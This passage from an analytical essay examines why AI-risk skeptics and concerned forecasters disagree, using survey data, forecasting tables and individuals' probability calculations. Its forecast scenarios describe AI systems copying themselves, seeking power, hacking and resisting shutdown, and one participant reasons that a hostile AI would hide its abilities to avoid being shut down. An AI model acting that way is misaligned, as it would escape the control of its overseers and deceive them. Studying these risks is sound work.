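Combining the two people's odds puts the chance of a positive finding at 22%. On that basis, answering the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement on a logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues translate this into 1.2 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a fall from 22.7 to about 21.7 points, or 4.6%. By either calculation, answering the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95% of the gap.

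A positive finding would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected agreement comes from the case where years pass without the finding and Yael becomes slightly less worried. The skeptic Blake's estimate is already too low to fall much, so it would barely change whatever the evaluators report.

A positive finding looks more important for the group medians. It would move the median skeptic from 0.1% to 1% and leave the median concerned participant at about 25%. The ratio between them would fall from 250 to 25, although the gap in percentage points would hardly change. Some caution is needed, because the median skeptic would have reached only 0.25% in the ten-minute version of the question.

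The skeptics' estimate of how much they would learn from this question also depends on their belief that a positive finding is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the estimate using the concerned group's probabilities of a positive finding and the skeptics' own reactions to one. The skeptics' median value of information rose about 120-fold, and the question moved from eighth to second in their ranking. If the concerned group is right about what evaluators will find, skeptics will learn far more from this question than they expected.

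### Why demonstrations would move some skeptics and not others

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the skeptics, despite distrusting theory, would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This fits some of the skeptics well. After a positive finding, Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, and Gus from 0.5% to 5%. Kim called a self-spreading AI "an incredibly scary thing" and thought a single mistake might release one even if most AI systems were well behaved. Gus thought the finding would mean that people were building systems that were hard to control and moving toward independence.

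These two raise their estimates steeply once an evaluator confirms part of the theory, as we would expect if their estimates were low because they distrust untested theory.

Blake thought the evaluation question measured whether evaluators could pressure a model into worrying behaviour, and would have given a far lower chance to a model behaving that way unprompted. Even that would not have moved Blake's estimate much. In an earlier discussion, a moderator had suggested a question in which a person asks an AI to do something harmless, such as book a table for dinner, and it responds by copying itself, gathering resources and resisting shutdown. Blake called this only "somewhat useful" as a crux, because Blake already thought such behaviour plausible and thought a limited scare might reduce the risk by prompting people to act. Serious physical harm would matter a little more to Blake, and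 continuing or worsening harm more still, but not radically, because Blake saw extinction within 77 years as such a high bar.

Blake's estimate therefore depends mainly on beliefs about how hard people are to wipe out and how well they would respond. Showing that AI can copy itself does little to challenge those beliefs. James had similar reasons for thinking the finding would not mean disaster was likely. The AI might be barely able to copy itself, nothing in the question required it to harm anyone, and a positive result would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

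Participants forecast whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples, in different domains, of AI systems pursuing instrumental goals such as acquiring resources. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the skeptics 14%, but the median person on either side did not expect the answer to change their estimate of catastrophe. Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show this behaviour, and thought such results would only mean that people would not trust AI to act independently. Ume, a concerned participant, thought the behaviour was easy to demonstrate.

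Even a disaster would leave most skeptics with low estimates. One of the longer questions described two AI-caused events within three years of each other, the first killing at least 10,000 people or causing $1 billion of damage, and the second killing at least 100,000 or causing $10 billion. If both happened, the median skeptic would put the probability of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. That is thirteen times the starting figure, but still below the lowest estimate any concerned participant gave.

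Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising to 1%, so they must think the evidence that would alarm them is unlikely to appear. This does not explain why their estimate would stop at about 1% after they saw that evidence.

Five skeptics raised their estimates during the study, and none said a demonstration was the reason. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after coming to worry about a period in which AI systems gain control over people but are not yet clearly superior. Another learned how worried some of the technology's developers were, and also reread the definition of catastrophe. A third reflected that 77 years is a long time. So people who say they distrust theory can still change their minds by thinking, although most of these changes were small.

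### Whose change of mind counts

Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For skeptics, it was whether the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament, whose median estimate for extinction caused by AI had been 0.38%, would give at least 5% in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say their estimates had halved.

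| Share of the maximum value of information (median) | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. Gus explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments did not convince Gus now, a change in their conclusions might not matter either, depending on their reasons.

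Answering this question would also widen the disagreement more than answering any other. Riley, a concerned participant with an estimate of 30%, would lower it to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a skeptic with an estimate of 0.0000001%, would not change it in either case. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the expected gap between their estimates would grow from 30 percentage points to about 33.

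The zero is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems, because one question describes superforecasters becoming about thirteen times more worried, while the other describes researchers becoming half as worried. A skeptic at 0.1% who hears that researchers have gone from 20% to 10% learns that they are moving towards the skeptic's own view, and has little reason to go lower. A fairer test of whether skeptics trust these researchers would have been to ask how they would respond if the researchers' estimates doubled.

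These cruxes also don't identify the evidence to look for. A skeptic who would raise their estimate if other superforecasters raised theirs is forecasting reasonably, but they are assuming that something will have persuaded the others, without saying what.

### Events that people interpret in opposite ways

The most informative question of all for the concerned group was whether world output would, in some year by 2070, be at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%. Every skeptic's estimate was lower than every concerned participant's.

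The 22 participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would become more worried about existential catastrophe, eight less worried, and four would not change their estimates. In the concerned group, six would become less worried and five more worried.

Vincent and Stella, both concerned, show how this happens:

| | Chance of the growth | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
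| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% |

Vincent reasoned that AI able to transform the economy has a lot in common with AI able to end the world. Stella pointed out that the question excluded production by AI outside human control. Any growth that counted would therefore show that people had learned to control very powerful systems, and that control would have to fail later for a catastrophe to happen. Both arguments are causal, so a preference for causal arguments does not determine how a person will respond to new evidence.

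The evaluation question divided the concerned group too. After a positive finding, five of them would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, partly because dangerous AI would seem closer, but Ume would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought evaluators would be unlikely to test such abilities in an open enough setting, and that a system that displayed them anyway would probably not be hostile, since a hostile system clever enough to evade shutdown would be foolish to reveal itself.

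### How a real incident would count

The wording of these questions can help in judging actual events. If an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers without authorisation, that would be evidence about its ability to acquire resources, one of the three abilities in the evaluation question. It would be weaker evidence about whether the agent can copy itself or avoid being shut down. Zoe, a concerned participant, thought avoiding shutdown was the hard part. Copies running on rented cloud computers leave records that people can trace, so the AI would probably need to hide on hardware it had hacked. The question also requires an evaluator to reach a conclusion about all three abilities, so a break-in alone would not be enough.

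The question about developers disabling an AI system fits a break-in better. It requires a system that cost at least $10 million to develop to engage in at least one instance of power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking, infiltrating the control systems of infrastructure, taking over bank accounts or resisting attempts to curtail its activities. Its developers must then try to disable or destroy it. Temporarily restricting it would be a borderline case. If the question resolved positively, the median concerned participant's estimate would be 30%, but the median skeptic's would be only 0.2%.

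Participants' comments suggest what they would want to know about such a case. Blake would ask whether the AI acted unprompted. If evaluators had told an agent to attack a practice target and it went on to attack a real one, its behaviour would fall somewhere between following instructions and acting on its own. James would look at whether people responded with better safeguards. Some concerned participants would be reassured if evaluators had caught the behaviour early, while others would take the behaviour as a sign that less time remained.

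Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people forecasting how they would react to an AI resisting shutdown may picture different events. A concerned participant may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines one that only technically meets the definition. Their predicted reactions could differ even if they would react identically to the same real event. Actual incidents could therefore bring the groups closer together than the 2023 answers imply, because everyone would be looking at the same facts. Incidents could also push the groups further apart than those answers imply, since the two sides could still disagree about what the facts show.

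The 2023 answers are people's forecasts of how later events would change their minds. To learn whether either side has changed its estimate, someone would have to ask the same people again and record their reasons along with their estimates.

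## Other explanations for the gap

Besides trusting different kinds of evidence, the skeptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study came from different communities, knew different literatures and expected AI to overtake humans at very different dates. Any of these other differences could contribute to the gap in their estimates, and some could be causes or effects of epistemic style.

### Selection and recruitment

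Much of the 2023 gap came from how the organisers chose participants. They picked skeptics for their low estimates and concerned participants for their high ones. The 2022 tournament did not select people this way, so it gives a rough idea of how much the selection added. Its AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters', while the 2023 groups' estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold difference counts equally, the tournament gap is about 40% of the 2023 gap. The studies used different definitions and people, but choosing participants with extreme views could account for more than half of the 2023 gap on that scale.

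Recruitment may also explain part of the remaining eightfold gap. The tournament's experts included researchers from leading AI laboratories and generalists from think tanks that work on existential risk. The experts were more than four times as likely as superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. For the 2023 study, the organisers began with names from Open Philanthropy staff and then searched more widely, including at the research organisations Rethink Priorities and Epoch. People in such a network tend to read the same essays and talk to one another, so their eleven estimates may be much less independent than eleven estimates from strangers.

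High estimates also come from outside that network. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 14.4%. Worried researchers may be more willing to answer such surveys, and a few very high answers can raise a mean. Even so, many people who were not recruited through effective altruism gave estimates within the concerned group's range.

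Selection also makes it impossible to tell from the groups' membership whether training in forecasting lowers people's estimates. Several concerned participants had strong forecasting records, and two skeptics were domain experts. But the organisers only wanted people for the concerned group if they expected high estimates from them, so the worried forecasters there are not evidence about forecasters in general.

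Epistemic style could partly explain the recruitment effect. People who find long theoretical arguments convincing are more likely to join a community that discusses them. Organisers who recruit through that community therefore also select for that style, even if they never ask about it.

### Familiarity with AI safety

People with low estimates may not know the arguments for high ones. Field looked for evidence of this by surveying people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, along with about 100 PhD students, some of his professional contacts and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. The 111 people who replied, about 10%, rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

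Many respondents did not know the AI safety concepts. 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but his results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The average answers to four of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), varied by occupation:

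| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who knew the AI safety concepts were also more worried. One of these concepts was scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

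His evidence for this is modest. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The sample included at most ten or so safety researchers, who knew the concepts and were much more worried than everyone else, and a small group like that can produce a good part of a correlation this size. The people who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject. Respondents rated statements instead of giving probabilities, so their answers can't be used to calculate how much of a gap between 0.12% and 20% a lack of familiarity would explain.

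Concern could lead to familiarity with the literature instead of the reverse, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Many respondents were also concerned without knowing the literature. Although 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, fewer than half knew even the alignment problem well or fairly well.

Field's survey included a small experiment that bears on cause and effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages:

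- a summary of alignment worries by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and textbook author;
- a general warning about new technologies by Bill Joy;
- a vivid account of near-future AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, for comparison.

Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to attribute to the passages. The test was weak because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

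Lack of familiarity with the arguments may explain why some AI engineers have never considered the risk, but it is a poor explanation for the skeptics' estimates. In the 2023 study, the skeptics got far more exposure to the arguments and could afterwards list most of the concerned group's best ones, yet their median estimate barely rose. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on near-term questions, which is evidence against a large general difference in knowledge.

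Familiarity can also depend on epistemic style. Someone who distrusts thought experiments has little reason to learn the vocabulary of a field that uses many of them. One of Field's respondents complained about the assigned reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending trends such as Moore's Law into the future, so they distrusted extrapolation as well as theory. Field compares his results to the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between people who take an engineering approach, starting from problems in existing AI systems, and people who take a philosophy approach, reasoning about very advanced systems and using thought experiments where necessary. This distinction is close to a difference in epistemic style, and it exists among people who all know machine learning.

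### The wording of the question

Much of the variation in public estimates may come from people answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures for "P(doom)", the popular name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, that range from 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to the paper, many experts give no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction, a wider existential catastrophe or a permanent loss of power.

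The 2023 study avoided this problem by putting the same questions to both groups. But the size of the gap still depended on which question they answered:

| Outcome caused by AI | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
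| Any of a list of severe outcomes by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the same list by 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The chance that a few people would survive explains only part of the gap. Asking about the deaths of 60% of humanity instead of extinction lowers the ratio between the estimates from 167 to 32. This closes about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale, but the difference in percentage points grows.

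Including still more outcomes brings the ratio below five, even with the deadline still at 2100. The table's last two rows cover three kinds of extinction (AI causes it intentionally, AI causes it unintentionally, or people use AI to cause it), a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The skeptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about some of these outcomes. For example, their median probability that AI misuse would push the average life rating below 4 by 2100 was 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group. The two groups' totals therefore partly reflect worries about different disasters.

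The separate questions about extinction by 2100 show where the groups were furthest apart:

| Cause of extinction | Skeptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI, unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
| People misusing AI | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |

Forecasters disagree much more about what AI systems would do themselves than about what people would do with them. Relying on past cases would explain this pattern, because people have often used new technologies to kill, but no machine has ever pursued its own aims against humanity. Believing for causal reasons that AI will remain a tool would also explain it, so the pattern cannot show whether the disagreement comes from forecasting style or from beliefs about AI.

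The answer format can also affect estimates. The public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk in odds than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect in the tournament, since most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both groups in the tournament answered in the same format, so it can explain the gap between them only if it affected one group more than the other. Nobody knows whether it did, though people whose estimates are close to zero have more room to change them by a factor of ten or a hundred.

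The time people spend on a question can also change their answers. Rosenberg and colleagues first gave participants about ten minutes to consider two AI-caused disasters of increasing size. The disasters were then among the events that would most have raised the concerned group's estimates of existential catastrophe. When participants later spent about an hour on the same subject, the median concerned participant said the disasters would lower their estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Conditional estimates like these are fragile, but the groups' main estimates were steadier. At both the start and end of the study, every skeptic's estimate was below every concerned participant's.

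### Different timetables

The two groups agreed that AI would become very capable this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never", which implies that they thought displacement less likely than not.

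The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. They thought a small share of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They expected machines to master physical skills later than intellectual ones, and thought AI might run out of useful training data. The median skeptic also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of cost, a collective decision or some other reason, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

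When the survey asked about the list of severe outcomes period by period, the answers differed in the same way:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of the outcomes by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the skeptics' column adds up to more than 100%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as spreading the risk more evenly over the thousand years. They did so compared with the concerned group, but they still put the risk per century much higher before 2200 than after it. Their figures work out to about 10% per century until 2100, 12% in the next century, and 2% to 3% per century after that. The concerned group thought that people who survived the 21st century would be almost safe, presumably because they would have learned to control AI or built a stable arrangement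 with it.

The thousand-year question has both a later deadline and a broader outcome than the study's main question, so the groups' closer agreement on it doesn't show that they disagree only about dates. Measured by the ratio of the medians, most of the agreement comes from the broader outcome, which alone lowers the ratio from 167 to 4.6. In percentage points, the broader outcome widens the gap and only the later deadline narrows it.

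The survey that followed the 2022 tournament gives a cleaner test because it changed the deadline and kept the outcome the same. Assuming AGI by 2070, the AI experts' median forecast for human extinction was six times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and a little over twice theirs for extinction by 2200. Timing therefore seems to explain much of the disagreement about extinction, at least for that question. Forecasts for the year 3023 deserve less weight because nobody has evidence about conditions so far ahead, and the two groups may give similar figures only because both are very unsure.

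Differences in expected timing are the rival explanation most likely to result from epistemic style. Some skeptics argued that AI development, like building projects, would take longer than people expect. Others pointed out how long people usually take to adopt a new technology. A forecaster who trusts these base rates will expect AI to develop slowly and so give a low estimate of catastrophe by 2100. But the skeptics also made causal arguments about physical skills and training data. A forecaster who doesn't rely on base rates could accept these and expect the same delay, so we can't tell from the dates alone which kind of reasoning a forecaster used.

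### Personality and incentives

Conscientiousness, openness to experience and social pressure have been suggested as explanations, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure them. They cite research on motivated reasoning, in which people's wishes or loyalties influence their conclusions, and ask how much such factors drive beliefs about AI risk. They also leave for future work the questions of how much people follow their peers to fit in, and how much they treat a change in their peers' views as a sign of new evidence.

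Both groups could have incentives to keep their estimates. Someone who works on reducing AI risk would find it awkward to decide that the risk is negligible, and someone known for sober forecasts might not want a reputation for predicting the end of the world. Field's occupational averages partly fit this explanation, since industry staff were the most inclined to call the risks overstated and safety researchers were the least. But the averages would look the same if people chose their jobs because of their views. Contrary to a simple self-interest explanation, industry staff also disagreed more strongly than safety researchers with the claim that safety work wastes time, although the sample included fewer than 20 industry staff.

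Personality may affect people's estimates through their epistemic style, in which case the two explanations wouldn't compete. For example, openness to experience might make people readier to accept unfamiliar theories. Rosenberg and colleagues propose testing whether people who trust long theoretical arguments about AI also trust them in other debates, and whether that trust goes with personality, professional training or forecasting accuracy. If the groups differed only when discussing AI, that would suggest their beliefs about AI were shaping how they judged the arguments. If they also differed on subjects where they had no prior opinion, that would be much better evidence of a lasting difference in style.

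## A difference in belief or a difference in method

Two forecasters can give very different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe because they disagree about AI, disagree about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, or have different habits. The term "epistemic style" covers both trust and habits, but a forecaster's trust in such arguments and their habits would change for different reasons.

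A belief about AI is a claim such as "people could shut down a dangerous system in time", and evidence about AI systems and governments bears on it. A belief about reliability is a claim about a class of arguments, for example that long theoretical arguments about new technologies turn out right one time in fifty. The evidence for it is how earlier arguments fared, most of which were not about AI. A habit is something a forecaster does without any belief that justifies it, such as staying close to the first figure that comes to mind. Seymour Fox knew the histories of similar teams but did not consult them when he first guessed how long the textbook would take, probably out of habit.

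One person can have all of these at once. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander explains why he expects powerful AI later than one of the forecasters whose work he relies on. Part of the reason is belief, since he finds himself agreeing more with the picture of AI held by one of that forecaster's colleagues, who gives later dates. Part is trust, since the case for the early dates needs a many-step argument about computing power that he says he cannot entirely follow. He also admits to "cowardly Outside View reasons", and the word "cowardly" suggests a habit of caution that he does not fully endorse.

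### How much distrust a low estimate needs

A weight, w, can represent a forecaster's trust in the causal argument:

estimate = w × C + (1 − w) × B.

C is the probability of catastrophe that the causal argument gives when taken at face value, and B is the base rate. Suppose C is 30% and B is 0.1%. A forecaster who gives them equal weight gets about 15%. To get the skeptics' final median of 0.12%, the forecaster would have to give the argument a weight of 0.067%. Even if the base rate were zero, the weight would be only 0.4%.

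Suppose a forecaster thinks the causal argument has probability w of being sound, that 30% is the right figure if it is, and that the base rate is right if it isn't. The rules of probability then require this weighted average. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.12% would have to think the argument has about a one in 1,500 chance of being sound. Someone who gives it even a 10% chance has to put the probability of catastrophe at 3% or more.

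Other ways of averaging give low estimates more influence. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds, where odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. With equal weights, 30% and 0.1% then average to about 2%, and a 3% weight on the argument gives the skeptics' median of 0.12%. If the base rate is 0.01%, slightly below the natural extinction rate for a mammal species, the weight can be as high as 30% with the same result. So a forecaster could take the argument fairly seriously and still reach the skeptics' median, but only by averaging this way and starting from a base rate that has little to do with AI.

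With the ordinary average, a very low estimate needs either near-total distrust of the argument or rejection of its premises, which makes C itself small. The final figure does not reveal which. This table shows what C would have to be, for several weights, to produce each group's final median in the 2023 study, again with a base rate of 0.1%:

| Weight on the causal argument | C needed for an estimate of 0.12% | C needed for an estimate of 20% |
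|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.14% | 40% |
| 25% | 0.18% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.3% | Impossible |
| 1% | 2.1% | Impossible |
| 0.067% | 30% | Impossible |

A forecaster who rejects the premises of a causal argument can reach 0.12% however much they trust such arguments. Because no argument can give a probability above 100%, a forecaster at 20% must give the argument a weight of at least 20%, unless they start from a much higher base rate, such as the rate of losses among large animals.

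Most skeptics probably both distrust the method and disbelieve some of the premises. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises gave low probabilities to the later ones, so they at least partly disagreed about what would happen. But someone who thinks that elaborate stories seldom come true may also express that distrust by giving a step 5% instead of 40%, and an observer would then record it as a belief about AI.

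Giving all causal arguments a single weight is also crude, because people can trust causal reasoning about how fast computers will improve but not about the goals a future AI system would have.

### One forecaster's changing estimates

Few people publish their premises, weights and final figure together, but Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, did so twice. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%*, Robins (2025) considered eleven claims, any of which might defeat the argument that AI will destroy humanity. They included the claims that AGI will not come soon, that greater intelligence brings moral goodness, and that people will catch a misaligned system in time. His probabilities for the claims gave a 30.6% chance of doom, which he called his inside view.

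He then multiplied this figure by three discounts for evidence he thought the argument left out:

- 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had failed;
- 0.2, because superforecasters gave very low estimates;
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials seemed unworried.

The result was 2.76%. Later that month, he read a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour in AI agents. He then lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would turn out aligned without special effort from 40% to 15%. His inside view rose to 37.5% and his final estimate to 3.38%.

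The three discounts multiply to 0.09, so his final estimate could not have gone above 9%, even if he had become certain of the causal argument. He had also believed before he started writing that the figure was between 1% and 5%.

Robins then defended his reasoning to Liron Shapira, a podcast host who puts the chance of doom at about 50%. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira attacked the discounts one at a time. He objected that people will always find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the danger ahead. He mentioned a forecasting group that had put the chance of AI catastrophe at 32%, and he read out warnings from former national security officials. He also complained that Robins could have chosen adjustments that would raise the estimate, such as one for the regularity of mass extinctions on Earth.

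Robins changed the discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and his estimate rose from 3% to 8%. His inside view was 38% in both calculations, so none of the increase came from a new belief about AI. Before this change, when Shapira asked him to forget the arithmetic and consult his intuition, Robins said 3%. He denied choosing the discounts to match his intuition, and said he had already been thinking along those lines. After the change, he said his gut feeling was about 5%. His intuition may have lagged out of habit, or it may have reflected something the calculation left out.

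Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, came to a much higher figure, with his inside view now at 42.2%. Some of his beliefs had become more optimistic. A year of AI incidents short of catastrophe had persuaded him that dangers would emerge gradually, and he raised his estimate of the chance that people would stop a misaligned system in time from 20% to 30%. But he had grown more pessimistic about other questions, including whether intelligence brings goodness.

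The larger change was in how he treated other evidence. He dropped the discounts for failed predictions and unworried insiders. For superforecasters, he replaced the discount with a 60% weight on their median estimate of 0.88%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Changing one thing at a time shows how much each contributed:

| Change | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate in June 2025 | 3.4% |
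| No discount for failed predictions of doom | 4.5% |
| No discount for unworried insiders | 7.5% |
| 60% weight on superforecasters' median instead of a discount | 15.5% |
| Inside view raised from 37.5% to 42.2% | 17.4% |

Robins's new beliefs about AI added 1.9 points of the 14-percentage-point increase. They would have added only 0.4 points if he had raised his inside view before changing anything else. On a logarithmic scale, the new beliefs account for about 7% of the change in either order, and his treatment of the other evidence accounts for the rest. Robins said most of the increase came from changing his model.

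He gave reasons for each change of method, most of them about evidence. He decided that AI warnings belong with warnings by leading experts that their own field might cause human extinction, rather than with the prophecies of cranks. The only other case he found of such expert warnings was nuclear weapons. He thought he had been naive about insiders, many of whom had since spoken up, including more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help pace AI progress. He trusted superforecasters less because they had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. These are beliefs about which sources are reliable, and they changed when he learned more about the sources.

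Robins had much less basis for his choice of weight. He called 60% largely arbitrary and added that he could have combined the figures logarithmically instead. Averaging the log-odds of the same two figures with the same weights gives 4.9%. This would have reduced his estimate by a factor of 3.5, a larger change than everything he learned about AI that year had produced.

Robins is one person, and his weights do not cleanly separate base rates from causal arguments. He gave 60% of the weight to a group's estimates, which rest partly on its members' own causal arguments. The group's 0.88% was for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, a broader outcome than the doom he was estimating. This error hardly matters, because replacing 0.88% with zero would lower his result by only half a percentage point.

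It also matters little which forecasters he chose to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's near-term questions, so he had some reason to give the weight to AI experts instead. The AI experts' 2022 median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, and using it would have given him 19.9%.

### What podcast guests disagree about

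Most people who argue about AI in public never give weights or probabilities. *Why They Disagree* looks for the source of their disagreements in their arguments. Its September 2026 version covers episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. Three language models did the work, two of them independently and the third comparing and combining their answers. They extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and sorted the supporting premises into five types:

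- factual premises, about what is or was the case;
- forecasts of what will happen;
- causal premises, about what leads to what;
- evaluative premises, about what is good or bad;
- definitional premises, about what a word covers.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and judged 82% of the pairs contradictory. Then they listed the points on which each pair conflicted. They called a conflict a root if it would remain after the others were resolved.

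If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns below would match.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional (the remainder) | About 4% | About 5% |

Optimists and pessimists argued mostly about what causes what and about what will happen, and less often than expected about facts or values. Causal disagreements were 11.5 percentage points more common than expected (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9). The researchers also sorted the causal arguments into stories, and the most common story on each side was a belief about AI. The pessimistic one was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, and the optimistic one was that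 there is no credible route to superintelligence soon.

After adjustment for topic, pessimists and optimists used a similar mix of premise types. If pessimists relied on theory and optimists on the past, pessimists should have used more causal premises and optimists more factual ones. Pessimists did use slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.9 premises to the optimists' 5.5. That fits the skeptics' complaint about length, but a difference of less than half a premise can't explain much.

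But none of the five types is for claims about method, so the models had no way to label a disagreement as one about how to reason. For example, the models compared Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who thinks the risks are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replied that an existential risk gives no second chance. They disagreed about whether past technologies are a suitable reference class for AI, but the models labelled this a factual disagreement.

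The same thing happens in the debate about jobs. Optimists mainly argue that earlier technologies created new jobs to replace the ones they destroyed, and pessimists say that AI breaks the pattern because it can do cognitive work. The models classified 47.8% of root disagreements about employment as forecasts, compared with 18.9% of premises. A researcher interested in epistemic style would want to know how many of those forecasts depended on whether past cases apply. The factual type has a similar problem because it combines past frequencies with facts about today's AI, so two sides could have the same share of factual premises and still rely on base rates to different degrees.

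The extraction seems sound, since two reviewers examined 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check the classification of disagreements. For 76% of conclusions, the models also had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. Guests on one programme are a narrow sample, and what they say to a host may differ from the reasoning that convinced them. *Why They Disagree* is good evidence that the public disagreement is about AI's future and not mainly about values, but it is weaker evidence against a difference in method.

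### Do agreed facts close the gap?

Researchers could separate belief from method by asking forecasters to assume the steps of the causal argument one at a time. Of the two invented forecasters, the concerned one gave each of the four steps 70%, for a total of 24%, and the skeptical one gave each step 20%, for a total of 0.16%. If both fully trust the argument, they differ only about the steps. But a skeptic could also reach 0.16% by agreeing on 70% for every step, putting a weight of only 0.25% on the argument, and putting the rest on a base rate of 0.1%.

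| Steps assumed to have happened | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic who doubts the steps | Skeptic who distrusts the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| First two | 49% | 4% | 0.22% |
| First three | 70% | 20% | 0.28% |

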